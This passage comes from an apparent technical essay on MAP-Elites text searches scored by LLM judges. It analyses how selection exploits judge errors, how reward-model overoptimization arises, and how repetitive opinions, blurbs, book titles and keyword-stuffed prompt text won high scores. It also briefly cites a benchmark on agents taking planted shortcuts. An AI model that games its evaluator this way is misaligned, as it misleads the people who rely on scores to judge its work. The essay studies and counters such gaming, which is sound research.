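- 9,900 are something else, and the judge labels 297 of them as limericks.

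The judge is right 97% of the time about whether a poem is a limerick, yet only 90 of the 387 poems it places in the limerick cell (23%) are limericks. If limericks made up 20% of all the poems judged, 88% of the poems in the cell would be limericks.

Only one poem stays in the cell, and choosing it by score can further lower the odds that it is a limerick. A limerick has to follow a strict form, and a poem that doesn't may read better. Suppose the cell has received eight poems, two of them limericks, and the other six score one standard deviation higher on average. The chance that a limerick is kept is then about 5%, compared with 25% if form made no difference to the score. If the judge scored limericks higher, selection would raise the odds instead.

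Coverage does not reveal this problem. If the judge mislabelled 3% of other poems as limericks, a run of 200 poems without a single limerick would still fill the limerick cell 99.8% of the time. These rates are invented, and the known mistake in Bradley and colleagues' poetry archive was the reverse, as GPT-4 labelled poems in limerick verses as hymns. But any rare category is vulnerable, because even a small error rate applies to the many texts outside it.

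On a continuous axis such as sentiment, the extreme cells are often the rare categories. If the true descriptor values and the judge's errors both follow bell curves of equal width, a text is on average only half as far from the middle as the judge places it. The human labels from 2023 fit this pattern, since the judge's clearest mistakes were mostly neutral texts placed towards one end of the axis.

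### Random error and systematic bias

A judge's error has a part that changes each time it scores the same text and a part that stays the same. If the changing part has variance r and the fixed part has variance b, the average of k scores has an error variance of

b + r / k

Some searches score each text repeatedly to reduce judge error, but this reduces only the random part of the error. If error varies as much as quality, and half of the error variance is random and half is fixed, the elite's expected true quality is 1.77 with one score per text. Averaging ten scores raises it to 2.01. Even an unlimited number of scores would raise it only to 2.05, and the elite's score would still overstate its quality by about 1.02 on average.

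GPT-4's repeated ratings of the same poem varied by at most one point, but this limits only the random part of its error. A judge that gave a 9 to every poem about moonlight, good or bad, would be perfectly consistent. Scores based on answer probabilities should vary even less, because the same model normally assigns nearly the same probabilities to the same prompt each time. Almost all of the error in these scores is therefore fixed, meaning that it repeats whenever the judge rescores the same text.

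Using several judges helps only where their biases differ. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites 2023 work which found that groups of reward models reduced exploitation of flaws in the score but did not eliminate it, as one would expect if the models share some of their mistakes.

Fixed bias is also more dangerous than random error in a search because offspring can inherit its causes. A new text can copy a feature the judge overrates, such as a sentence about moonlight, and such features may be easier to copy than quality. Suppose an elite has 1.77 standard deviations each of extra quality and of error, and its offspring keep 40% of the quality and 80% of the error on average. The offspring then have 0.71 of extra quality and 1.42 of error, so before any further selection, error makes up two thirds of their score advantage, up from half in the parent.

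If one of these offspring has a different descriptor, it carries the bias into another cell, where it may fill an empty space or replace a better text and then become a parent. Competition within cells slows this, because a single overrated text can replace only one elite. But once its descendants have spread, comparing their cells won't expose the bias, because the scores are all too high for the same reason.

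### MAP-Elites with noisy measurements

In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) measured how random error affects MAP-Elites. They added small, normally distributed errors to both quality and descriptors in three tasks: a mathematical test function, a simulated arm and a six-legged walking robot. The archives had about 10,000 cells, so a small error could move a solution into the wrong one. After the search, they measured each elite 50 times to find its correct cell. Fewer than 20% of the elites from ordinary MAP-Elites were in the right cell.

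MAP-Elites normally measures a solution only once, so a solution with a lucky score keeps its cell until another scores even higher. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) estimated this effect on four simulated robot tasks. They remeasured every elite 512 times, moved it to the cell that matched its median result and recalculated the QD score. The score consistently fell by a larger share for ordinary MAP-Elites than for any of the methods designed for noisy measurements.

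MAP-Elites usually did worse on this measure than a version that generated random solutions instead of changing existing ones. On a two-dimensional walking task, the random version even had the higher QD score after correction. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps producing slight variations of its elites, which amounts to measuring nearly the same solution repeatedly until one copy scores high by chance.

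This explanation applies to text even if the judge always gives the same text the same score. Each small rewording is a new text, which the judge scores with a somewhat different error. A search that produces 50 versions of one story and keeps the top-scoring version therefore selects for errors that raise the score as well as for better wording. Rescoring the winner wouldn't reveal this, because it would get the same score, but scoring several paraphrases of it might.

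Flageat and Cully also describe a bias towards solutions whose descriptors vary a lot from one measurement to the next. These solutions are more likely to land in several cells, so they survive more easily. The equivalent in a text archive would be a story whose label from the judge changes with minor details. The burglary story that filled four cells on Bradley and colleagues' genre axis looks like such a case, though one example can't show that the search favoured it for this reason.

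### When more selection makes texts worse

In the bell-curve model, true quality keeps rising as n increases, even if much of the score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it can fall instead. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. A small model then picked the best of n answers to a prompt, and the large model graded the choice. The grade, R, first rose and then fell, following the formula

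R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) / n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the chosen answers from the writer's usual output. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model, and the grade peaks at d = α / (2β). The value of d is 1.90 when choosing from 100 answers, 2.43 from 1,000 and 3.16 from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it up to 60,000.

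Independent, normally distributed error can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the small model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model might learn to reward length and keep rewarding it even when answers became tediously long. The fall was smaller for larger reward models. MAP-Elites may reach unusual texts sooner than this kind of selection, because it is designed to fill cells at the extremes of each axis.

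The models in that experiment are old, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported a similar pattern in models that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' answers, so it too relied on a model instead of people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the height of the peak depends on the data used to train the reward model. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and smaller models picked from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable gain rose roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of training comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. A curve based on ln M fitted almost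 as well for the smallest model, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Their theory treats selection as a choice among independent bell-curve draws with noisy feedback, much like the model in this section's table. The amount of selection and the information in the training data each limit the gain, and the lower limit applies. Once the training data sets the lower limit, more candidates can't make up for what the reward model never learned. A prompted judge has no comparable M, so a user can't use the formula to decide when to stop a text search, but the same kind of limit may apply.

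### How real searches differ from the calculation

The assumption of n independent texts fits Bradley and colleagues' fixed-prompt baseline better than it fits their search. In MAP-Elites, a hundred texts in one cell may include dozens of near-copies, which leaves less to choose from. But the search also builds on earlier winners, so it can reach scores that independent sampling would almost never produce. Because these effects work in opposite directions, 1.77 is neither a forecast for a real archive nor an upper limit. Cells also receive unequal numbers of texts, and the judge's errors may grow as the texts become stranger.

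Experiments with text archives have tested only parts of the theory. Human ratings flatten above a score of 0.995, which fits the prediction that scores lose meaning at the top, but ordinary error, a rare flaw or inherited bias could each cause this. Guo and colleagues stored three scores per text and regularly rescored some elites, but their experiments did not isolate the effect of doing so. To measure how much elites' scores overstate their quality, people would have to rate both elites and unselected texts from the same run. To find out whether quality peaks and then declines, they would also have to rate archives from several points in the search, but Bradley and colleagues had people rate only elites from completed runs. Testing for inherited bias would also require comparing the judge's errors on parents with its errors on their offspring.

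## What the texts in judged archives look like

The appendix of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* prints many elites with the judge's score and two readers' average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Some elites are clear cases of judge exploitation, in which a text scores well because of a flaw in the judge or its question. Others failed for different reasons, and readers liked some of them a lot.

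Imagining how a careful person would answer the judge's exact question helps explain why a bad text scored well. If the person would give the same answer as the judge, the question is at fault; if not, the judge misread something. If none of the permitted answers is right, the problem is the list of answers. The writing model may have introduced the flaw in the text, but whether it stays in the archive depends on the judge and its question.

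### Opinions that repeat themselves

The elite at the positive end of the sentiment axis begins "At a restaurant, I would rather eat vegetables and plant-based foods than meat." The second sentence repeats this and adds that these foods taste better. The third repeats the second but ends with an exclamation mark. The judge gave this text 0.999 and the readers gave it 2.5. Another elite states a preference for scrambled eggs at breakfast three times. The judge gave it 0.998 and the readers gave it 2.5.

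A careful person would have said "yes" to both texts, because the question asked only about the topic. The question is therefore at fault, at least for allowing repetitive texts to pass. It is harder to tell whether repetition raised the scores. A text from the middle of the same kind of search states eight times that vegetables are better for you than meat, and it scored only 0.852. An earlier text, which complains that plants give the writer gas and does not repeat itself, scored 0.953.

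The two elites also repeat the question's phrase "vegetables and plant-based foods", five times in the restaurant text and six times in the one about eggs. But the phrase alone isn't enough for the highest scores either. One text that uses it scored 0.731, perhaps because it says the writer eats such foods because they are healthy but not whether the writer likes them. The highest scores may require the phrase, a stated preference and a reason, and a repeated sentence can supply all three again. Scoring the restaurant text without its third sentence would be a simple way to test this.

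Readers gave perfect ratings to all five opinions from the fixed prompt. None of these opinions contains the phrase, and the judge scored each of them lower than any of the five from the search. If these texts had competed for a single cell, the search would have thrown out the ones that readers preferred.

The same model wrote both sets, so it could write opinions that weren't repetitive. A likely reason it stopped doing so is that its prompts began to include repetitive elites.

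### Leftover prompt text

Another set of opinions came from a search that started without the hand-written examples. One elite begins with the opinion that vegetables are healthy but don't taste good. It continues with the line "Here is a random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", repeats the opinion, and ends with the same line again. The judge gave it 0.999 and the readers gave it 2. All five texts in the set contain an introductory line like this.

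The announcement comes from the writer's prompt, where it introduces each example. A model that continues this pattern will finish one opinion and then introduce the next, so the mistake began with the writer. The announcement had already appeared by iteration 60, in a text that scored only 0.437. In a different version of the search, a text that was little more than an announcement scored 0.562. The announcement alone therefore doesn't earn a high score, but the topic question gives the judge no reason to mark it down.

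One text's high score is harder to blame on the question. The text begins "Some people think that eating vegetables makes you a good gardener" and adds that eating meat makes you a hunter. Nothing in it says whether the writer likes vegetables, so a careful person should have answered "no". Both readers gave it the lowest rating, but the judge gave it 0.998. The same judge gave 0.679 to the researchers' own example about vegetables and pulses, which also leaves out the writer's preference. The leftover announcements may have made the difference, since they mention the topic two more times, but no test isolates their effect.

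### Stories that only describe a story

The question for stories was stricter, but the judge still gave high scores to some blurbs that praise a story instead of telling one. In a search on the genre axis that also started without examples, four of the five texts shown to readers were blurbs. One says that a story about a politician and a "spook" has a lot of suspense and is well written. Another begins "A great story. The characters were believable, and the plot was very exciting." The judge scored the four blurbs between 0.977 and 0.998, while both readers gave each of them a 1.

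The judge had to decide whether the text *contained* a high-quality short story. A blurb doesn't, so the high score was the judge's error. The judge may have treated the praise as evidence of quality. But a text from a later example of the same kind of search scored 0.995 without any praise. It gives a book title, announces a short story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician, and summarises the situation. The judge may instead have responded to a clear statement that this is a story with the two required characters. Removing the praise from the blurbs and scoring them again would help to decide between these explanations.

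The judge's high scores for texts with book titles are another misreading, because the question listed titles as undesirable. In one search on the ending axis, all five texts shown to readers begin with *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* and the name of its author, John le Carré. One turns Alec Leamas, the novel's spy, into a wealthy politician. The judge scored these texts between 0.977 and 0.996, while readers gave them an average of 2.6.

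The question also listed repetition as a fault, but the judge gave 0.998 to an elite consisting of one sentence written twice: "The son of a rich politician is being blackmailed by a foreign spy." The readers gave it a 2. Unlike the repetitive opinions, this text should have failed the question as written.

The titles and blurbs originate with the writing model. Without examples, its prompt was only an introduction to a story about a spy and a politician, and on the web a book description often follows such an introduction. Titles appeared within the first few iterations after the starting batch and were still common 450 iterations later. Hand-written examples made them rarer but didn't eliminate them. In one search that started from examples, an elite with a spy hero scored 0.99 and ended with the same le Carré title.

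### Missing characters and a useful pun

Some stories lack one of the two required characters. In two texts from the shuffled prompt, the rich man is a businessman or a city contractor instead of a politician. The judge gave them 0.924 and 0.940, and the readers gave both 2.5. The judge seems to have accepted a rich man as close enough to a politician. The writer produced these texts without a search steering it, so the judge was too lenient even on ordinary output.

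The judge was not always lenient. It gave 0.321 to a story with no spy, in which a giant stone rises from the floor and crushes a politician. It gave the same score to an elite about a wild-eyed stranger and a "spooky voice", which has neither a spy nor a politician. The readers also thought the second text was bad and gave it a 1. It was an elite only because the search had found nothing better for the most extreme horror cell.

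The horror end was difficult because the stories had to be frightening and still involve a spy. Several texts use the word "spook", which can mean a ghost or a spy. In one elite, a strange sight emerges from a politician's cup of coffee, and "the spook" plans to poison him. The judge gave this text 0.818 and the readers gave it 2. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the readers marked it down because the spy plays no direct part in the action. The pun may have helped the text meet both demands, but it could also be accidental.

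Another solution was to make the frightening thing itself the spy. In a text from iteration 59 of one search, a rich man finds that his daughter's faceless doll is "a dangerous spy". In another from more than 440 iterations later, a spy doll with scary red eyes tries to kidnap a politician's baby. The early idea kept shaping what the search wrote for an entire region of the archive. The later texts scored only 0.622 and 0.731, so the judge wasn't rewarding nonsense.

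### Elites that readers liked

The judge gave each of the following five stories exactly 0.977, in response to the same question about quality.

| Story | Average reader rating |
|---|---|
| A spy follows a politician's daughter, is attracted to her and begins an affair | 5 |
| A politician asks a psychic whether a captured spy murdered his son | 5 |
| A spy records a politician planning a bribe, and henchmen kill him before he can expose it | 5 |
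| George Smiley saves himself, a politician and the people of England, after an opening le Carré title | 2.5 |
| The blurb about believable characters and an exciting plot | 1 |

The default search on endings produced a set of stories that averaged 4.8, so the good ones here are not flukes. In three of its elites, a politician hires a spy to steal something, and the politician's son recognises the spy. The authorities execute the spy in the most tragic cell and charge him with treason in the next one shown. He escapes in a cell near the middle. Both readers gave all three stories a 5.

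These stories are as similar to one another as the burglary stories with different security arrangements, but they differ in their endings, as the axis intended. A writer could learn something by comparing three endings to one plot. The readers rated each text separately, though, so a shared plot could not lower the ratings. A 5 for a text of a few sentences also didn't mean that the story was ready to publish.

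The search without examples also produced some good texts. When it changed only one prompt example at a time, a text about how spinach and kale leave the writer "bloated and tired" scored 0.991, and both readers gave it a 5. The five opinions shown from that version averaged 4.3. Starting without examples made bad elites more common, but other parts of the search clearly affected quality too.

### The same kind of search with images

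*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which MAP-Elites produced pictures that a model scored highly but people did not. The experiment offers a clue about whether the generator or the evaluator is responsible for such elites. The model was a neural network trained to label objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The search used many kinds of object as goals and, for each kind, kept the image that the network labelled with the most confidence. One model therefore supplied both the categories and the quality scores, as in the text archives.

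The search found images that people could not recognise but that the network labelled with near certainty. The researchers report that evolving images for one kind of object at a time led to the same results, so MAP-Elites was not the reason. They preferred MAP-Elites because it needed less computation.

Some of the images came from compositional pattern-producing networks, small networks that tend to draw regular patterns. The search started with very simple networks and added parts over time. People had already used the same kind of network to draw recognisable objects on the website Picbreeder, and the classifier could recognise pictures made there. The main difference was that people did the selecting on Picbreeder, while the classifier did it in this search.

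The Picbreeder case resembles that of the opinions, where the same model wrote better texts from a fixed prompt than from examples chosen by the judge. The comparison is imperfect because Picbreeder users built on one another's pictures over long chains.

A classifier can make this mistake and still do its usual task well. If yellow and black stripes are enough to tell school buses from everything else in a set of photographs, a classifier can label every photograph correctly by looking for stripes. A search will then turn up images of stripes without wheels, windows or a road that score just as well as real buses. The judge that accepted blurbs may have learned a similar shortcut, since most texts that announce a spy story go on to tell one.

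The same three researchers also presented this kind of search favorably in two papers on "innovation engines", published in 2015 and 2016 with "automated creativity" in their titles. On this reading, the classifier's labels are useful even when they are wrong, because they push the search in many directions at once, and a pattern that looks little like a school bus may still be a striking picture. Bradley and colleagues cite the fooling images when they warn about exploitation of the judge, and the innovation engines as forerunners of their own method.

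Both readings can apply to the same elite, depending on what the user wants. In one story from the horror side of the archive, which the readers gave 3.5, a politician finds a huge snake under his pillow and suspects that it is a spy. Someone collecting odd ideas might value it more than a competent story about stolen documents, but someone who needs 20 finished stories might not. A blurb is of little use to either user. Even on the favourable reading, a person has to decide which elites are interesting, because the model's confidence doesn't measure how interesting they are.

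### Poems with the wrong number of lines

The poetry experiments had no reader ratings, but a poem's line count is easy to check. GPT-4 rated one romantic "sonnet" 7 out of 10, although it has three lines instead of fourteen. It begins "Emerald seas sway beneath" and ends with love as "an anchored constant". It is close to the poem that started the search, which the researchers describe as a haiku and which also has three lines, with green waves and a grey sky.

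The writer contributed to the error by keeping the old poem's length when asked for a new poem. The lack of a "none of these" label doesn't fully explain the choice, because haiku was on the list and a haiku normally has three lines. GPT-4 may have given more weight to the subject, since love is a traditional theme for sonnets. The wording of the question also contributed if "closest" can refer to either form or subject.

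The better-rated of the two romantic sonnets printed got a 9, although it has 12 lines instead of 14. GPT-4 gave a 7 to a limerick of the normal five lines and a 9 to one with five verses of five lines each. Calling the longer one a limerick is defensible because each verse has the usual rhyme pattern, though a reader might call it a series of limericks. Its higher rating is a problem if a user expects the best limerick to be a single short, neat verse.

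Bradley and colleagues observe that the higher-rated hymns, limericks, ballads and sonnets tended to be longer and to fit their genres better. The better fit holds for the sonnets, since a 12-line poem is closer to the standard 14 lines than a 3-line one, but it is doubtful for the limericks. The question about quality didn't mention form, so GPT-4 could rate a long poem highly for its imagery even if its length made it a less typical limerick.

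Some of the highly rated lines also rhyme but make little sense. A hymn rated 9 rhymes "alluring enigma" with "a stirring stigma". A happy ballad, also rated 9, finds happiness "in the commonest lye", a caustic chemical, probably because the lines around it end in "sigh", "cry" and "sky". GPT-4 both wrote and judged these poems, and it gave them the highest rating among the printed examples. Without human readers, it is unclear how much such lines would have bothered people.

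The poems have similar settings too. Seven of the ten printed examples contain the word "emerald", which isn't in the starting poem but was probably suggested by its green waves. Neither genre nor tone measures imagery, so a search can fill every cell with poems that share a setting, such as a wet field.

### Pseudo-literary prose

More recent tests suggest that judges can also prefer impressive-sounding nonsense in prose. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, showed OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their "reasoning" features on, which let a model work through a problem before it answers.

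The News' *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences sparking academic concern* reports that the models rated sentences out of 10 for literary quality. The starting text was very plain and began "The man walked down the street. It was raining."

Starting from one text is a good way to test a judge because the researcher knows what changed between versions, whereas two texts in the human ratings of the archives usually differ in plot, length, style and category. But the starting text is so plain that a reader could reasonably prefer a vivid sentence to "It was raining", even if the vivid one didn't quite make sense. Comparing an ornate version that makes sense with an equally ornate one that doesn't would be most informative. Ratings from readers who didn't know which versions were supposed to be nonsense would also help, since a line from a surrealist poem might fail the same test.

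Heilig's tests suggest how a judged archive could go wrong, although they didn't use MAP-Elites and don't show what an archive would contain. If a judge rates each more far-fetched version slightly higher, a rewriting search can reach complete nonsense in small steps, because each new version replaces its parent and becomes the text that the writer embellishes next. This might happen most easily in a cell for "dark" or "mysterious" texts, where vagueness can pass for mystery.

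The finding also fits larger studies of writing, in which a Llama judge gave every AI story a perfect creativity rating and GPT-4o usually disagreed with expert editors. Those studies used different judges and texts, so their results agree with this one only broadly. People can also write text deliberately to manipulate a judge, but none of the examples here required deliberate manipulation.

### Training the writer on judged texts

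Heilig told the news agency AFP that the problem matters when developers try to give AI human-like aesthetic and moral judgement. One concern is that a developer could use a judge's ratings to train a writing model. In an ordinary MAP-Elites search, the writing model stays the same and only its prompts change. If training taught the model to produce what a judge overrates, the fault could appear in response to new prompts. Heilig's tests measured how models rate text, not how they write after such training.

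Bradley and colleagues tried a small experiment of this kind in 2023, using the fine-tuned judge instead of GPT-4. On the task that combined genre and ending, they paused the search, trained the story-writing model on up to ten of the highest-scoring texts from each cell, and then resumed. They did this once in some runs and at regular intervals in others.

Training the writer didn't improve the judge's scores. The best set-up with repeated training averaged a QD score of 78.7 out of 100, compared with 84.1 for the standard search. A single round of training lowered the score by an average of 3.1 points when it changed the whole model, and by 0.3 when it changed only small added layers. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the writer learned to imitate the existing elites too closely and stopped producing texts that could enter the archive.

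A model trained on its judge's favourite texts may therefore stop producing varied texts while still producing ones that score well. This result comes from one old model and one task, and training directly on the judge's ratings could give a different result. The experiment reported only the judge's scores, so it doesn't show whether readers would have found the trained model's stories better or worse.

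## Changes to the judge and the search that have been tested

A bad elite can come from the judge, the question it answers, or the texts the search starts with, and researchers have tried changing all three. They have tested only a few of these changes in controlled experiments inside a MAP-Elites text search, mostly in 2023. The rest of the evidence comes from judges used for other tasks.

The judge's compute use matters because it evaluates every text, including those the search discards. A run of 2,000 texts with one diversity axis needs 4,000 judge calls, since each text needs one call for quality and one for the axis.

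| Change | Evidence from text archives | Judge calls for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the judge's prompt | Tested in 2023 | 4,000, with longer prompts |
| Hand-written starting texts | Tested in 2023 | 4,000 |
| Panel of three judges | Proposed in 2023, not tested | 12,000 |
| Pairwise comparison | Used in 2026, not compared with ratings on the same task | About 4,000, or 6,000 if the judge sees both orders |
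| Rubric with three separate scores | Used in 2026, not compared with one score | 8,000, or 4,000 if one answer gives all three |
| Three quality scores per text | Used in 2026, effect not isolated | 8,000 |
| Separate judge for the final archive | Tested only elsewhere | 4,040 |
| Rule in place of the axis question | Used in 2026 | 2,000 |
| Human audit | People rated finished archives in 2023 | 4,000, plus readers' time |

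### Giving the judge examples

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* normally prompted its judge without worked examples. In a test on story genre, Bradley and colleagues added two, four or eight examples to the prompt for the axis question. People then rated and labelled stories from the resulting archives.

| Examples shown to the judge | Average human rating (1 to 5) | Agreement on genre |
|---|---|---|
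| 0 | 3.43 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.10 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.93 | 67% |
| 8 | 4.03 | 57% |

With four or eight examples, readers liked the stories more but disagreed more often about where they belonged. All eight figures are consistent with 30 human judgements per row, for instance from two readers for each of 15 stories. In that example, if the stories' average ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two rows has a standard error of about 0.37, so the rise from 3.43 to 4.03 could be chance. The fall in agreement, from 24 of 30 judgements to 17, is somewhat harder to attribute to chance.

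Examples about genre unexpectedly improved quality, possibly because the judge became laxer about genre. If the judge accepts any story as romance, the search has more candidates for the romance cell, so the winner can be better written but less romantic. Readers' labels fit this explanation, since they called stories from the archives made with examples "horror" or "neutral" more often than "romance", while their labels for the archive without examples were spread more evenly. Bradley and colleagues also mention that the order and wording of the examples may have affected the results.

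Eight examples may be worth including for someone who plans to read all 20 elites and keep the best three, because wrong labels do little harm in that case. Someone who wants to offer readers a collection of romances needs accurate labels and would do better without the examples. At the rates in the table, a reader would dispute about 9 of the 20 labels with eight examples and 4 without any.

### Starting from hand-written texts

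The default search started from three texts the researchers had written. Bradley and colleagues compared this with a search whose first texts came from a prompt without examples. They tested both searches with the default method of making variations, which replaced all the examples in the writer's prompt each time, and with a slower method that replaced only one. The figures below are human QD scores, each from five texts.

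| Task | Default, no seeds | Default, seeds | Slower, no seeds | Slower, seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 0.350 | 0.617 | 0.833 | 0.739 |
| Story genre | 0.200 | 0.767 | 0.286 | 0.683 |
| Story ending | 0.600 | 0.933 | 0.500 | 0.867 |
| Mean | 0.383 | 0.772 | 0.540 | 0.763 |

Hand-written seeds doubled the mean score under the default method, and the average human rating rose from 2.2 to 3.9. No other single change to the search improved human ratings as much, and this one requires no judge calls. The judge's QD scores were somewhat higher with seeds, but the difference was within the margin of error, so a user who compared the two searches by QD score alone might have concluded that the seeds weren't worth writing.

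The seeds can't have made the judge more accurate, because they don't appear in its prompt. They make the writer less likely to produce the blurbs, book titles and leftover announcements that this judge overrates. The judge would still overrate such a text if one appeared later.

The exception is opinions under the slower method, where the set without seeds scored higher and had a higher average rating (4.3 against 3.7). The lower of the two annotators' scores was 0.700 for both sets, but the higher was 0.967 without seeds and 0.778 with them. The exception therefore depends on one person's view of five short texts in each set.

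Seeds also reduce variety, since they pull the search towards what the user already had in mind. For a simple task such as a short opinion, starting without seeds and changing the prompt slowly seems a reasonable way to look for surprising results. I am much less inclined to recommend it for stories, where the same combination scored 0.286 on genre.

### Panels of different judges

Bradley and colleagues proposed replacing the single judge with several different models, hoping that their blind spots would be uncorrelated. They didn't test this, but later work on other tasks suggests the gain would be modest.

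Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies the same classification questions. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 items, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

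effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Finding the best judge requires human labels, but a user who can collect some may do better to use them to choose one judge than to run all nine.

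Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a panel could do for an archive. Suppose each judge's error varies as much as true quality, each cell keeps the best of 100 independent texts, and the search uses the panel's average score. In standard deviations of quality:

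| Judges | Effective votes | Elite's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.99 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 2.08 | 0.95 |
| 9 with independent errors | 9.0 | 2.38 | 0.26 |

Three judges give most of the benefit of nine with a third of the judge calls. However, the table uses a correlation between judges measured on classification tasks. Their scores could be more correlated on fiction if they all rate ornate prose highly.

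A panel may be more useful for finding doubtful texts. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority verdict when they disagreed. But judges can agree and still be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, used two judges that agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled some of the hardest runs, and of the 23 on which the judges agreed with each other, their verdict matched the human label on only 18.

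### Comparing two texts directly

MAP-Elites only requires comparing a new text with the current elite, so the judge could read both and choose the better one. This would avoid the ties that arise when a judge gives every competent story the top score. It would also stop an elite from keeping its place because of one lucky rating, since the judge would reassess it against each new candidate.

Fresh judgements also put good elites at risk of being replaced by worse texts. Suppose an elite is better than its rivals, but the judge wrongly prefers each new rival with a probability of 40%. The elite then has a 0.6% chance of surviving ten comparisons, and a cell may go through a hundred in a run of 2,000 texts. A stored rating gives the elite more protection. Requiring a rival to win more than once would also reduce the risk, but it would take more calls.

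Ishida and colleagues used direct comparison in QD-Rec, but only for recommendations that the judge didn't consider novel, so the number of comparisons depended on the task. In the search for papers for a start-up researcher, nearly 780 of 1,000 recommendations stayed in the archive as novel, so at most about 220 needed a comparison. In the search for customers for an online course, the final archive had only 82 entries, so the great majority of recommendations probably needed one. A run, including the writer's calls, cost between about $13 and $62. On the children's-book task, the reader's own star ratings replaced the comparisons. Ishida and colleagues didn't try both methods on the same task, so the effect of the comparisons is unknown.

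*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes another search of this kind, in which debating strategies evolve through tournaments within separate categories. The judge reads a debate and decides which of two answers is correct. The researchers could score persuasion and truth separately because the questions have correct answers, which isn't possible with stories.

Judges can also favour a text because of its position among the options. In a preference test, all nine of Kohli's judges favoured the first option, even though the prompt included a warning against this. Ishida and colleagues shuffled the order, which turns this bias into random error. A more thorough remedy would be to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and keep the current elite if the two verdicts differ.

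### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one general question with several specific ones. Guo and colleagues combined GPT-4's three scores for creative writing inside their search:

quality = 0.4 × coherence + 0.3 × fluency + 0.3 × relevance

Separate scores show which condition a text has failed, but in a weighted sum, high scores can offset a low one. If each scale starts at zero, a smooth and coherent text that is off topic still gets 70% of the maximum. For example, if the topic is a spy and a politician, a story that includes neither could still score well. Setting a minimum for each score would prevent this. Guo and colleagues didn't compare their rubric with a single question, so it isn't clear how much the rubric helped.

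The best evidence for detailed feedback comes from prompt optimization rather than MAP-Elites. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote a research agent's prompt in response to judges' feedback. When the feedback covered each dimension separately, the improvement carried over to 120 new tasks. When the feedback was a single number, performance on new tasks got worse. Each result is an average of only two runs. In most MAP-Elites text searches, the model writing the text never sees the judge's feedback, so a similar benefit would require including the judge's rubric comments in the rewriting prompt.

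A specific criterion can also be easier to exploit than a vague one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimizer whose judge heavily weighted certain keywords. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a meaningless stock passage full of those keywords, and the scores went up.

The same paper shows the risk of adjusting a judge's wording on a small sample. The researchers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 code directories, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54 and each counted once, the judge matched 12 of the 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A rubric adjusted to agree with a few favourite stories should therefore be tested on stories that weren't used to adjust it.

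### Scoring elites again

Guo and colleagues ran a MAP-Elites search that compared texts by the median of three scores and rescored 10% of the elites in every generation, but they did not measure the effect of either step.

If a judge's error varies as much as quality, and half the variance of that error is random, averaging three scores would raise an elite's expected true quality from 1.77 to 1.94. That is a reasonable gain for a judge whose written ratings fluctuate, but scores based on answer probabilities hardly change when repeated, so averaging them would help very little.

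Rescoring only the texts that are about to enter the archive would take fewer model calls, since most candidates are rejected anyway. The published call counts are little help in choosing between such options. Guo and colleagues report 590 model calls for 500 evaluations on a coding task, but they also say that they used one mutation 35% of the time and that it takes nine calls, which alone comes to about 1,575 calls.

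### A judge kept out of the search

Scoring only the finished archive with a second judge takes just 40 extra calls for 20 elites. This gives a better estimate of how good the texts are, because the search had no chance to adapt to the second judge's particular errors, but it can't improve the texts.

How much better depends on how similar the two judges are. If their errors vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the second judge's expected score for an elite is

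true quality + ρ × (first judge's error)

In the example with equal variances, an elite has a true quality of 1.77, but the first judge scores it 3.55. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the second judge would score it 1.77 + 0.69 = 2.46. This removes about 60% of the overstatement, and the rest is error that both judges share.

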